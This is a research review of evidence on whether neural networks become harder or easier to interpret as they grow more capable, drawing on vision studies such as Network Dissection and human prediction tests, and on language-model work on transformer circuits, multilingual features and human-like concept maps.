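Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that the switch to general features depended on how often each feature occurred in the training set. Changing the penalty on large weights made no difference. Networks with very different sparsity all switched once each feature had occurred roughly ten times, although the pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions. By that rule, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens needs about ten million tokens of text, whatever the size of the model. Memorised examples and general features can also coexist. In one of Jermyn's runs with 30,000 examples,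 an example that occurred five times replaced one of the five general features.

A larger network trained on the same data has more room to memorise, so it might be harder to read. But very large networks often generalise well, a pattern known as double descent. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a drop in test error as the number of parameters becomes large relative to the data, contrary to classical theory. Henighan and colleagues varied both the width of the network and the number of examples, and found regions where a bigger network did worse on new data and others where more examples made it do worse. If readable features come with good generalisation, making a model bigger could make it easier or harder to read, depending on where it starts. Adding data is more likely to help, at least once there is enough to get past the region where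 more examples make the model worse.

Overfitting and superposition probably make each other worse. A feature that stands for one training example is active only on that example, which makes it as sparse as possible. Two such features are never active together, so they don't interfere the way the first and third features of the pentagon did. In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of memorised examples, as long as the examples share no features and the computer is precise enough. Olah suggested that overfitted models might be hard to read for this reason. People might understand each memorised feature by itself, but having so many of them makes heavy superposition more likely.

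He thought modelling limits might have the same effect. A model that handles 100 circle-like concepts with eight lines each has to store 800 rules instead of 100, so it is more crowded as well as more confused. A larger model that replaced the lines with circles would reduce both problems. Superposition would then fall as models got stronger, but the better concepts would be the cause.

### Diverse training data

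Another explanation is that the training data may be too uniform. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They could identify readable features in the network, such as detectors for coins and buzzsaws, only if it had trained on many game levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that readable features usually emerge at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level. These levels of abstraction range from simple visual patterns to whole objects and the rules of the game. If the data are too uniform, they argue, training does not reward the network for learning features that generalise.

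To test this, they trained networks of the same design on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged how readable eight features of each network were, without being told how many levels it had been trained on. The table gives averages over the networks and, in the last column, over the researchers as well.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
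|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Performance on new levels improved along with readability, while the size of the network stayed the same and performance on the training levels hardly changed. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background.

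The trend is large, but the judgements behind it were rough. For the networks trained on 100 levels, the four scores ranged from 4% to 53%. The researchers could sometimes guess how much training a network had received, because its predictions showed signs of memorisation. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

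A comparison within a single network supports them. CoinRun varies the layout of objects in a level but uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The readable features were in the layer that located objects. Earlier layers mostly held memorised combinations of colours, and later ones held mixtures that were hard to decipher. These layers all belong to the same model, so the model's strength can't explain why one was more readable than the others.

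Other observations are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. The researchers tried to add variety to the game's visual patterns, for example by generating the artwork at random, but their visualizations of what each feature responds to were no more informative than before. They suggested that the game still required little visual skill, so the network could keep relying on small clusters of pixels. Diversity may therefore help only when it stops such shortcuts from working.

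Even in the readable network, editing out the buzzsaw detector raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws only from 0.37% to 12.76%, compared with 32.20% when the researchers left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible. The network evidently had other ways of spotting buzzsaws, so its concept of one was still partly a collection of separate rules. Readability also depended on the network's design. The researchers had cut the number of convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, from twelve to five, because this gathered the object detectors into one layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with less readable features.

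If the diversity hypothesis is right, strength and readability will often rise together without one causing the other. Varied training data would produce networks that both do well on new material and have readable features, so a plot of readability against strength would show the upward part of Olah's curve. Hilton and colleagues also asked whether big enough models might acquire readable features through double descent, even without diverse data.

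### Separating strength from data and width

The simplest deflationary explanation on Olah's list is that the valley is specific to vision models. One commenter on the 2022 post guessed that discrete inputs, such as words or whole numbers, suit clean, logical algorithms, whereas an image model must use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. This would fit Nanda's remark that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret. If so, the valley would depend on the type of input, and a weak model with discrete inputs might never enter it.

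The other causes differ in what should happen when a researcher changes only the network or only the data.

| Cause of the confusion | Larger network, same data | Same network, more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling limits | Easier to read once the right concepts fit | No help while the right concepts don't fit |
| Superposition | Easier if width outgrows the number of features stored | Probably harder, with more features to store |
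| Overfitting | Could go either way | Easier |
| Lack of diversity | Little change | Easier |

Only modelling limits make the rise in interpretability a direct result of a model's strength. If they are the main cause, the rise should happen in any kind of model that improves enough, and Olah's forecast that models stay readable up to about human level has a real basis. If the main cause is superposition, the rise depends on width, and a model that gets stronger through depth or longer training might not show it. If the main cause is overfitting or a lack of diversity, the rise depends on the training data. A modest model trained on rich data could then be easy to read, while a much stronger one could remain obscure in any area where its training was narrow.

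The CoinRun experiment changed only the data, and readability rose steeply, which favours overfitting or a lack of diversity as the cause in that case. The cause is harder to identify in Olah's examples. Moving from handwritten-digit classifiers to AlexNet changes both the network and the data. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both use ImageNet photographs, but they differ in design as well as in strength.

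## Evidence from vision models

### Olah's ranking

The observations behind the inverted-U curve come from Olah's informal comparison of a few image classifiers. The easiest to understand has no hidden layer and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images. For each of the ten digits, the model has 784 weights, one per pixel, and it adds up the weighted pixels to get that digit's score. Printing the weights for the digit 3 as a picture shows where ink raises that digit's score and where it lowers it.

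Olah found that an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer is already very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks for MNIST or for CIFAR, a collection of tiny colour photographs, are perhaps slightly easier, because some of their filters (the small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image) look neat and recognisable. AlexNet is noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few units that make sense to people, and InceptionV1 is noticeably more interpretable than AlexNet.

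InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) dates from the mid-2010s, so the ranking provides no evidence about the stronger vision models that came later. It is also based on one expert's impressions.

### Counting units that match a concept

An early systematic comparison came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a set of images with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit of a network, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the regions above that level with the regions that carry each label, using the ratio

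IoU = area in both regions / area in either region.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio, the "intersection over union", is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of just under 8% is enough when the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area. But the networks ranked in the same order when the threshold was changed. The researchers score a layer by counting the different concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

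They applied this to the last convolutional layer of four networks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) list each network's depth and error rate in slides for a talk on the work.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Error rate | Rank by number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | over 100 | 4.4% | 1 |
| VGG | 16 | 8.5% | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 7.8% | 3 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 15.3% | 4 |

The most accurate network has the most concepts and the least accurate has the fewest. The less accurate of GoogLeNet and VGG has more concepts, but their error rates differ by less than a percentage point. The table is also consistent with Olah's view that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than AlexNet.

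But the number of concepts tends to grow with the number of units, and the layers differ in width. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study to a fifth network, DenseNet, which had the second-highest count. Dividing each count by the number of units in the layer put VGG first. The researchers also tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and simplified the layers after it. Accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added little. Some of ResNet's lead may therefore be due to layer width.

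In two further experiments, interpretability fell with little or no change in accuracy. Bau and colleagues replaced the units of a trained AlexNet layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that the next layer can exactly undo. The rotated network gives the same answers as the original, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, and the number of detectors dropped markedly. The rotation result also shows a limit of the method, which tests only single units. The rotated network still represents the lost concepts, but in directions that no longer line up with any unit.

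Some of the same experiments support the rising part of the curve. The researchers followed a single AlexNet through training and found that detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. The network's design, width and data stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain the change. The training task also matters. A network trained to recognise places had more detectors than one of the same design trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and recognising them all is useful.

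Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in Broden, so a unit will score badly if it responds to something people understand but Broden lacks, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. They asked crowd workers to judge the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Network Dissection labeled one unit "crosswalk" that people had described as responding to horizontal lines.

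This limitation matters most for superhuman networks. A unit can match nothing on the list because its concept is confused, or because its concept is clear but people don't have it. If the count fell for very strong networks, the drop alone wouldn't show whether their concepts had become alien, muddled, or too specific for the list.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A more direct test is to show people what a unit responds to and see whether they can predict its response to something new. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applies this test to nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranges from about 60% to about 85%. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is the model at the top of Olah's ranking.

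Some of the other models were wider or deeper, and one had been trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input. Two had learned from 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. Two were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them.

The researchers drew about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in total. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The eighteen reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images optimised to raise or lower the unit's activation. A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0.5. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks that excluded, for example, people who failed obvious questions or answered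 implausibly fast.

With real photographs, every model scored around 80%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. None of the eight newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the vision transformers and ConvNeXt scored slightly lower. With synthetic pictures, all the scores were lower and tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose. GoogLeNet and the network trained to resist misleading inputs scored highest on these pictures. The second of these scored much higher than an ordinary network of the same design, which suggests that the training method can matter more than size.

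The synthetic condition may favour GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed the technique for making such pictures mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the most important settings separately for each model, but could not revisit every choice. The same history may have helped InceptionV1 in Olah's own comparison, since he was judging models with these tools. Real photographs don't have this problem, and with them the trend is flat.

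Even 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme pairs, taken from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with real photographs dropped steeply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell nearly to chance. Participants had learned what activates a unit most, but this told them little about how it ordinarily behaves.

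An average over a whole model can also hide changes in individual layers. In both models trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were easier to predict than units in earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. More data may have made the later layers easier to understand and the earlier ones harder, with little effect on the average. The study also tested only single units, so superposition could be hiding readable features in any of the nine models.

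Human testing is too expensive to extend to whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. According to the project's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the human ranking of the nine models. It can be applied to far more units and models than human testing can, but because it agrees so closely with the human test, it probably also shares that test's faults.

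### A shortcut in the two-choice task

The human test has a serious fault. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, noticed that participants can often answer correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. For example, if many of the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is probably correct, and a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit detects.

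To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues reran the test on two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so anyone relying on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 27 points above, so the order reverses. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this test cannot be used to rank models.

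Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, however. Suppose that a participant who understands a unit always answers correctly, and that everyone else scores at the baseline. If b is the baseline and s the observed score, the share of cases in which people understood the unit is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

This gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The experiment is better evidence that the original ranking was unreliable than that the transformer is easier to understand.

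The other seven models have no such baseline. The two known baselines differ by more than six points, a large gap compared with the differences among models that all scored around 80%. Such differences in baseline could hide a real rise or fall across the nine models, or create an apparent one. The shortcut could exactly cancel out a steep trend only by coincidence, so the result is still some evidence against a large change.

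### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They also replaced single units with features from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final internal representation. All six models were vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labeled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone.

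To make the models comparable, the researchers ran the same 559 images through each one and picked the three features that mattered most to its prediction for each image. Many features were picked for more than one image, which left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature and nine real images that strongly activate it, with heatmaps marking where it activates.

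In the pointing task, they then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on two numbers. One is p, the share of the image where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot. The other is q, the share where it is less active than its own average. The score is

0.5 × p/q if p is less than q, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − q)/(1 − q) otherwise.

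A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. A click on a spot more active than 90% of the image scores 0.75 if the feature is concentrated in a small region, so that its average activity is higher than the activity in 80% of the image. The same click scores 0.9 if the feature is spread out and its average is higher than the activity in only half the image.

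In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model scored each description's plausibility by how well it matched the parts of the images where the feature was most active. The researchers also measured how closely people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. They recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives each model's scores, with the pointing scores multiplied by 100.

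| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

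ViT-B beats all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Differences in plausibility are larger than they look because the scale is narrow, with chance at 0.19 and the highest scores around 0.35. The size of the gap between ViT-B and the foundation models is less certain than its direction. Rescoring the clicks with a different kind of heatmap kept ViT-B first but cut its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4, and put the smaller ViT-S behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

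People were most confident about DINOv2, even though its features were the hardest to point to and produced the least agreement. So a model can seem easier to understand than it is, which is a reason to be cautious about any ranking based on impressions, including Olah's.

### What six models can show about capability

Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with performance on three vision tasks and found no significant relationship. The correlation between pointing scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 (p = 0.33). They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

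Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into labelled regions was not significant (p = 0.072). By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.48 with six models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to +0.54, which includes both a steep decline with capability and a moderate rise. All six correlations with classification and region labelling were negative. Only those with a third task, identifying which parts of an image belong to the same object, were close to zero.

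The sample also provides little evidence about the shape of the curve, because five of the six models are about the same size and none is weak. Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ in size but share the same type of training. The larger model, ViT-B, does better on pointing and agreement and equally well on plausibility, which slightly supports the view that interpretability keeps rising with size.

Locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, predicted the scores better, and its correlation with the pointing score was 0.91. Guessing probably doesn't explain this. The scoring formula gives random clicks an average of 0.75 − 0.5q, which is 0.35 for the concentrated feature in the example above and 0.5 for the spread-out one, so guessing would have favoured features with low locality. However, the correlation comes from only six models and deserves the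 same caution as the null result.

Colin and colleagues speculate that foundation models have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. This would be Olah's second fall, and these models do match or exceed people on many benchmarks. But DINOv3 is among the most capable models in the study, and its features were nearly nine points easier to point to than DINOv2's. If superhuman ability were the main reason foundation models are hard to understand, the newer model should have been harder. Diffuse features are a simpler explanation, and DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local ones. When half of each of nine different images lights up, participants have little evidence of what the concept is, even if it is a familiar one.

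### An inverted U in agreement with people

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) did find a clear inverted U, but for a different quantity, how well a network's activations match human judgments of image similarity. The study used a collection of small image patches, each with two versions distorted by changes such as blur, noise or altered colour. People had judged which version looked closer to the original. The researchers checked whether the network's activations for that version were also closer to its activations for the original.

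If four out of five people chose the first version, a network earns 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other. The Perceptual Score is the average of these values over all the patches, multiplied by 100. Because people disagree with each other, even a network that always chose the majority's answer would score only about 80. People score 73.9 and an untrained network scores 64.3, so a difference of one or two points between networks is larger than it looks.

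Kumar and colleagues trained 722 ImageNet classifiers of varying depth, width, training time and other settings. As accuracy increased, the classifiers' agreement with people first rose and then fell. Among ResNets, a six-layer network had the highest agreement score, 69.1. Shallower ResNets were less accurate and agreed less with people. Deeper ones were more accurate but also agreed less, with ResNet-18 scoring 68.5 and ResNet-200 scoring 67.6. ResNet-200 agreed with people about as much as a three-layer network whose accuracy was 45 percentage points lower.

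The pattern also appeared while a single network was being trained. A large ResNet agreed with people most after a few passes through the data and less and less after that. Varying most other settings also produced an inverted U. The exceptions were dropout and label smoothing, two techniques for preventing overfitting. The researchers measured many networks on both sides of the peak, so the downturn does not depend on extrapolating a fitted curve, the error Simonsohn's two-lines test guards against.

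A network can match human judgements of which image patches are similar without being interpretable. The Perceptual Score for a ResNet depends only on distances between activation patterns, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating the ResNet's activations would therefore not alter its score, but it might sharply reduce the number of recognisable units, as it did for AlexNet in Bau and colleagues' *Network Dissection*.

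Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between any of their interpretability scores and a model's agreement with people about fine visual similarity, the kind of agreement that Kumar and colleagues measured. But on one set of judgements about broad categories, such as which two of a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass are most alike, the models that agreed more with people also had features that were easier to locate and describe. That correlation, about 0.84 for pointing, again rests on six models.

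The peak is also in the wrong place for Olah's curve. The highest Perceptual Scores came from networks that were about 20% to 40% accurate, which means they put most photographs in the wrong category. On his graph, such networks would be in the valley or just starting to rise out of it. Agreement with people was already falling at accuracies too low to suggest that the networks had superhuman concepts.

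It is unknown why the Perceptual Score falls. Networks with low scores were not consistently less sensitive to distortions, which counts against the idea that good classifiers score worse because they learn to ignore distortions that don't change an object's category. Deeper networks scored worse even in their best layer, so the fall is not simply a matter of the best features being in one layer. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it. Judging blur and noise is a much less demanding task than recognising a thousand kinds of object, so networks might well reach their peak at it long before they become good at recognising objects.

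### The stretch of the curve that vision covers

The evidence from vision models best supports the claim that interpretability rises as weak networks become more capable. Olah's impressions and the counts from *Network Dissection* both indicate that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, and recognisable detectors appear in a single network as it trains. This support is only moderate because width and training data also affect the counts. The earlier fall in interpretability, from a linear classifier to a network with one hidden layer, is plausible but is based on Olah's experience with small digit classifiers, which none of the later studies included.

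Beyond InceptionV1, the results conflict. *Network Dissection* rates ResNet as much more interpretable than GoogLeNet, while the two-choice test showed no improvement in any ResNet. Both can be right, because *Network Dissection* counts the distinct concepts in a network's last convolutional layer, while the two-choice test averages over random units from many layers. The count can rise while the average stays flat. The average is more relevant to an auditor who needs to know about every unit, and it provides no evidence that interpretability keeps rising as models approach human performance.

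The predicted fall in interpretability at superhuman performance remains almost untested in vision models. Most of the models in these studies were trained or evaluated on human labels for everyday photographs, and a network can get better at reproducing those labels without learning any concept that people lack. A fair test would need a visual task at which models clearly outperform people, and a way to check what their features mean without relying on a list of familiar words.

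No study has used one method to measure interpretability across the whole range, from a linear digit classifier to the strongest current models. The existing results can't simply be combined, because they use different scales. Two studies that both cover GoogLeNet and the ResNets also conflict on whether interpretability is still rising with capability at that point.

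## Evidence from language models

Neel Nanda's objection to the inverted U concerns weak models. Olah had found tiny image models very hard to understand. In the conversation reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". If language models start out easy to interpret and only get harder, their interpretability declines steadily instead of following Olah's curve. Nanda had worked on two of the clearest examples of small models that people can understand.

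### Two readable transformers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. An attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has several heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from it in proportion to that weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains ordinary units and processes each token's list separately. Full models alternate the two kinds of layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer and no MLP.

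Everything in such a model is linear except the calculation of the attention weights, so its matrices multiply out into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out the effect of word position, the score of each possible next token is

score(next) = D(current, next) + Σ A(current, earlier) × V(earlier, next),

where the sum runs over all heads and all the tokens that a head can attend to. D lists which tokens tend to follow which. A is the weight that a head gives to an earlier token, and it comes from another table of how strongly each token attends to each other one. V lists how an earlier token, once attended to, changes the score of every possible next token.

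Suppose a text contains the word "keep" and its latest word is "in". With the invented values D(in, mind) = 1, A(in, keep) = 0.8 and V(keep, mind) = 3, the score for "mind" is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and anyone can trace it to three table entries. The tables also explain certain mistakes. If the same head has learned the phrase "keep at bay", with V(keep, bay) = 3, it adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the score for "bay" even after "in", because V does not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues describe errors of this kind. The model is readable in the sense that people can look up the reason for any prediction, but nobody will read all of it, since each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

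The other example comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so 7 + 8 = 3. They found that the network represents each number as a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of an angle.

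On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, which puts 7 at 210° and 8 at 240°. The network adds angles with the usual identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 7 and 8, the cosine of the sum is (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0, and the sine is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1. These are the coordinates of the point at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Because angles repeat every 360°, the network needs no separate step to compute the remainder.

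To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 are only 30° away and score 0.866. Adding a second circle, on which each hour takes up 150°, widens this narrow lead. There, 2 and 4 are 150° from the sum and score −0.866, so their totals across both circles are 0, while 3 has a total of 2. The next-highest scores now belong to 1 and 5, with totals of 1. The trained network used several circles in this way. Someone who knows the method can predict the network's answer to a sum that nobody has tried, which meets Sharkey and colleagues' demanding definition of understanding.

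### Whether small models refute the valley

An obvious reply to Nanda is that these networks belong to the transparent region at the far left of the graph. This is convincing for the attention-only model, since a set of lookup tables is similar to linear regression. One commenter on the 2022 post expected a sparse bag-of-words model to be the peak of the simple region. Such a model adds up a score for each word and ignores word order. If so, every language model that people have studied is further down in the valley. Another commenter thought GPT-style models might never leave the valley, because their only information about the world comes from scraped internet text.

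The addition network is harder to place at the far left of the curve. It multiplies its inputs together and has a hidden layer, as did the small digit classifier that Olah found very hard to understand. But it is weak only in size. It gets practically every sum right, using the correct concept. If strength means performance on the task, the network is near the top of the curve for modular addition, and Olah would predict that it is readable.

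Two replies from the earlier discussion of the causes of confusion also apply here. First, discrete inputs may favour clean algorithms, and modular addition, unlike recognising a dog, has a short exact solution that a network can find. Second, language features are sparse, which Olah gave as the reason for heavy superposition. A tiny model has room for few features of any kind, while a larger one can fit in many rare ones, which makes its units harder to read even if each feature is clean.

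Nanda's examples therefore refute the claim that small networks are always confused. They don't show whether interpretability recovers between models like GPT-2 and models of roughly human ability, the part of the curve that matters most for Olah's forecast.

### From neurons to features

In 2023, OpenAI made an early attempt to measure that stretch by having GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in other models. The researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. OpenAI reported that the method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Taken at face value, this is evidence that models get steadily harder to understand as they grow.

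However, the experiment used the same tool for models of every size, and it relied on a short description of each individual neuron. A neuron that helps to store several unrelated features has no accurate short description, and larger models may have more of these neurons. Researchers have since turned to features from sparse autoencoders, and they can use larger dictionaries for larger models. A low score for a model's neurons therefore no longer implies that its concepts are unclear.

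Researchers still disagree about how much switching from neurons to features helps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. This suggests that an explanation in terms of neurons need not have more parts than one in terms of features. Each part may still be harder to describe, because a neuron can be one of the few that matter for a given sentence and still respond to quite different things in other sentences.

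### Whether "cheese" and "fromage" merge

In 2025 Anthropic tested something close to the 2022 post's guess that a larger model would have a single concept for "cheese" and "fromage". Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which features were active. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, and language-specific features then shaped the output. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

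This result fits Olah's original explanation of the rise better than any other evidence from language models. Someone studying the stronger model has to learn one thing instead of the two in the weaker model, much as one circle replaced many straight lines.

However, the comparison covers only two models, so it can show a rise but can't locate a peak. The proportion also depends on the tool, since a larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. A feature that is active in both French and English may still be hard to name. The comparison supports the claim that concepts become more general with scale, which is only part of becoming easier to understand.

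### Human-like concepts and benchmark scores

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares many more models. It uses 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, who looked at sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. Earlier researchers had used these judgements to build a map in which objects that people consider similar lie close together.

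Studdiford and colleagues made a comparable map for each of 77 open language models, which ranged from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. An algorithm then placed the objects in a space of 30 dimensions to fit the answers. The researchers rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible and computed

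R² = 1 − (squared distance left over) / (total variation in the human map).

A value of 1 would mean that the two maps agree exactly.

Stronger models tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation with scores on BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, was 0.74. It was 0.71 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.36 for MUSR, a test of reasoning. The correlation with the number of parameters was 0.45, but parameter count had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other design choices. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Wider layers also predicted more human-like maps.

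This looks like the rising part of the curve, with strength mattering more than size. But part of the rise probably reflects models' ability to take the test. The maps come from a model's answers, not its activations, so a model that often fails to answer the question produces a noisy map whatever its concepts are like. Models without instruction tuning did tend to match people less well than expected from their BigBenchHard scores.

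FastText makes this concern more serious. It is a much older kind of system, far smaller than any of the language models in the study, and it gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The researchers compared these lists directly with the human map, without asking FastText any questions, and the two matched notably well. A very weak model can thus organise lions and banjos much as people do. This counts against the idea that weak models lack the capacity for human-like concepts, at least for ordinary objects.

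GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scores 90.9 on BigBenchHard, matched people less well than several open models with much lower benchmark scores. This could reflect a decline beyond some level of strength or a quirk of one model's training. Simonsohn's test would require fitting a slope to many models above that level. Kumar and colleagues found that image classifiers' agreement with people about distorted image patches began to fall while the networks were still poor at their main task. In contrast, agreement about everyday concepts appears to keep rising through most of the range of open language models.

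None of this measures interpretability directly. A researcher is more likely to find familiar categories inside a model that groups objects as people do, but the map doesn't show where or how the model computes those categories.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

Circuit studies come closer to that question. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, asked how many attention heads a model relies on for a given task, and whether the number depends on the size of the model or on its design. The study covers six models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and three tasks:

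- completing a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands a mango to someone, where the answer is Mary;
- continuing a repeated pattern, by predicting B after A when the random sequence has already contained A followed by B;
- recalling a fact, such as the capital of France.

For each task, Venkatesh switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. If this took only a few heads, the task depends on few heads, and its circuit should be easier to find and study. For each model family, the table includes only facts that every model got right.

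| Model | Names | Repeated pattern | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

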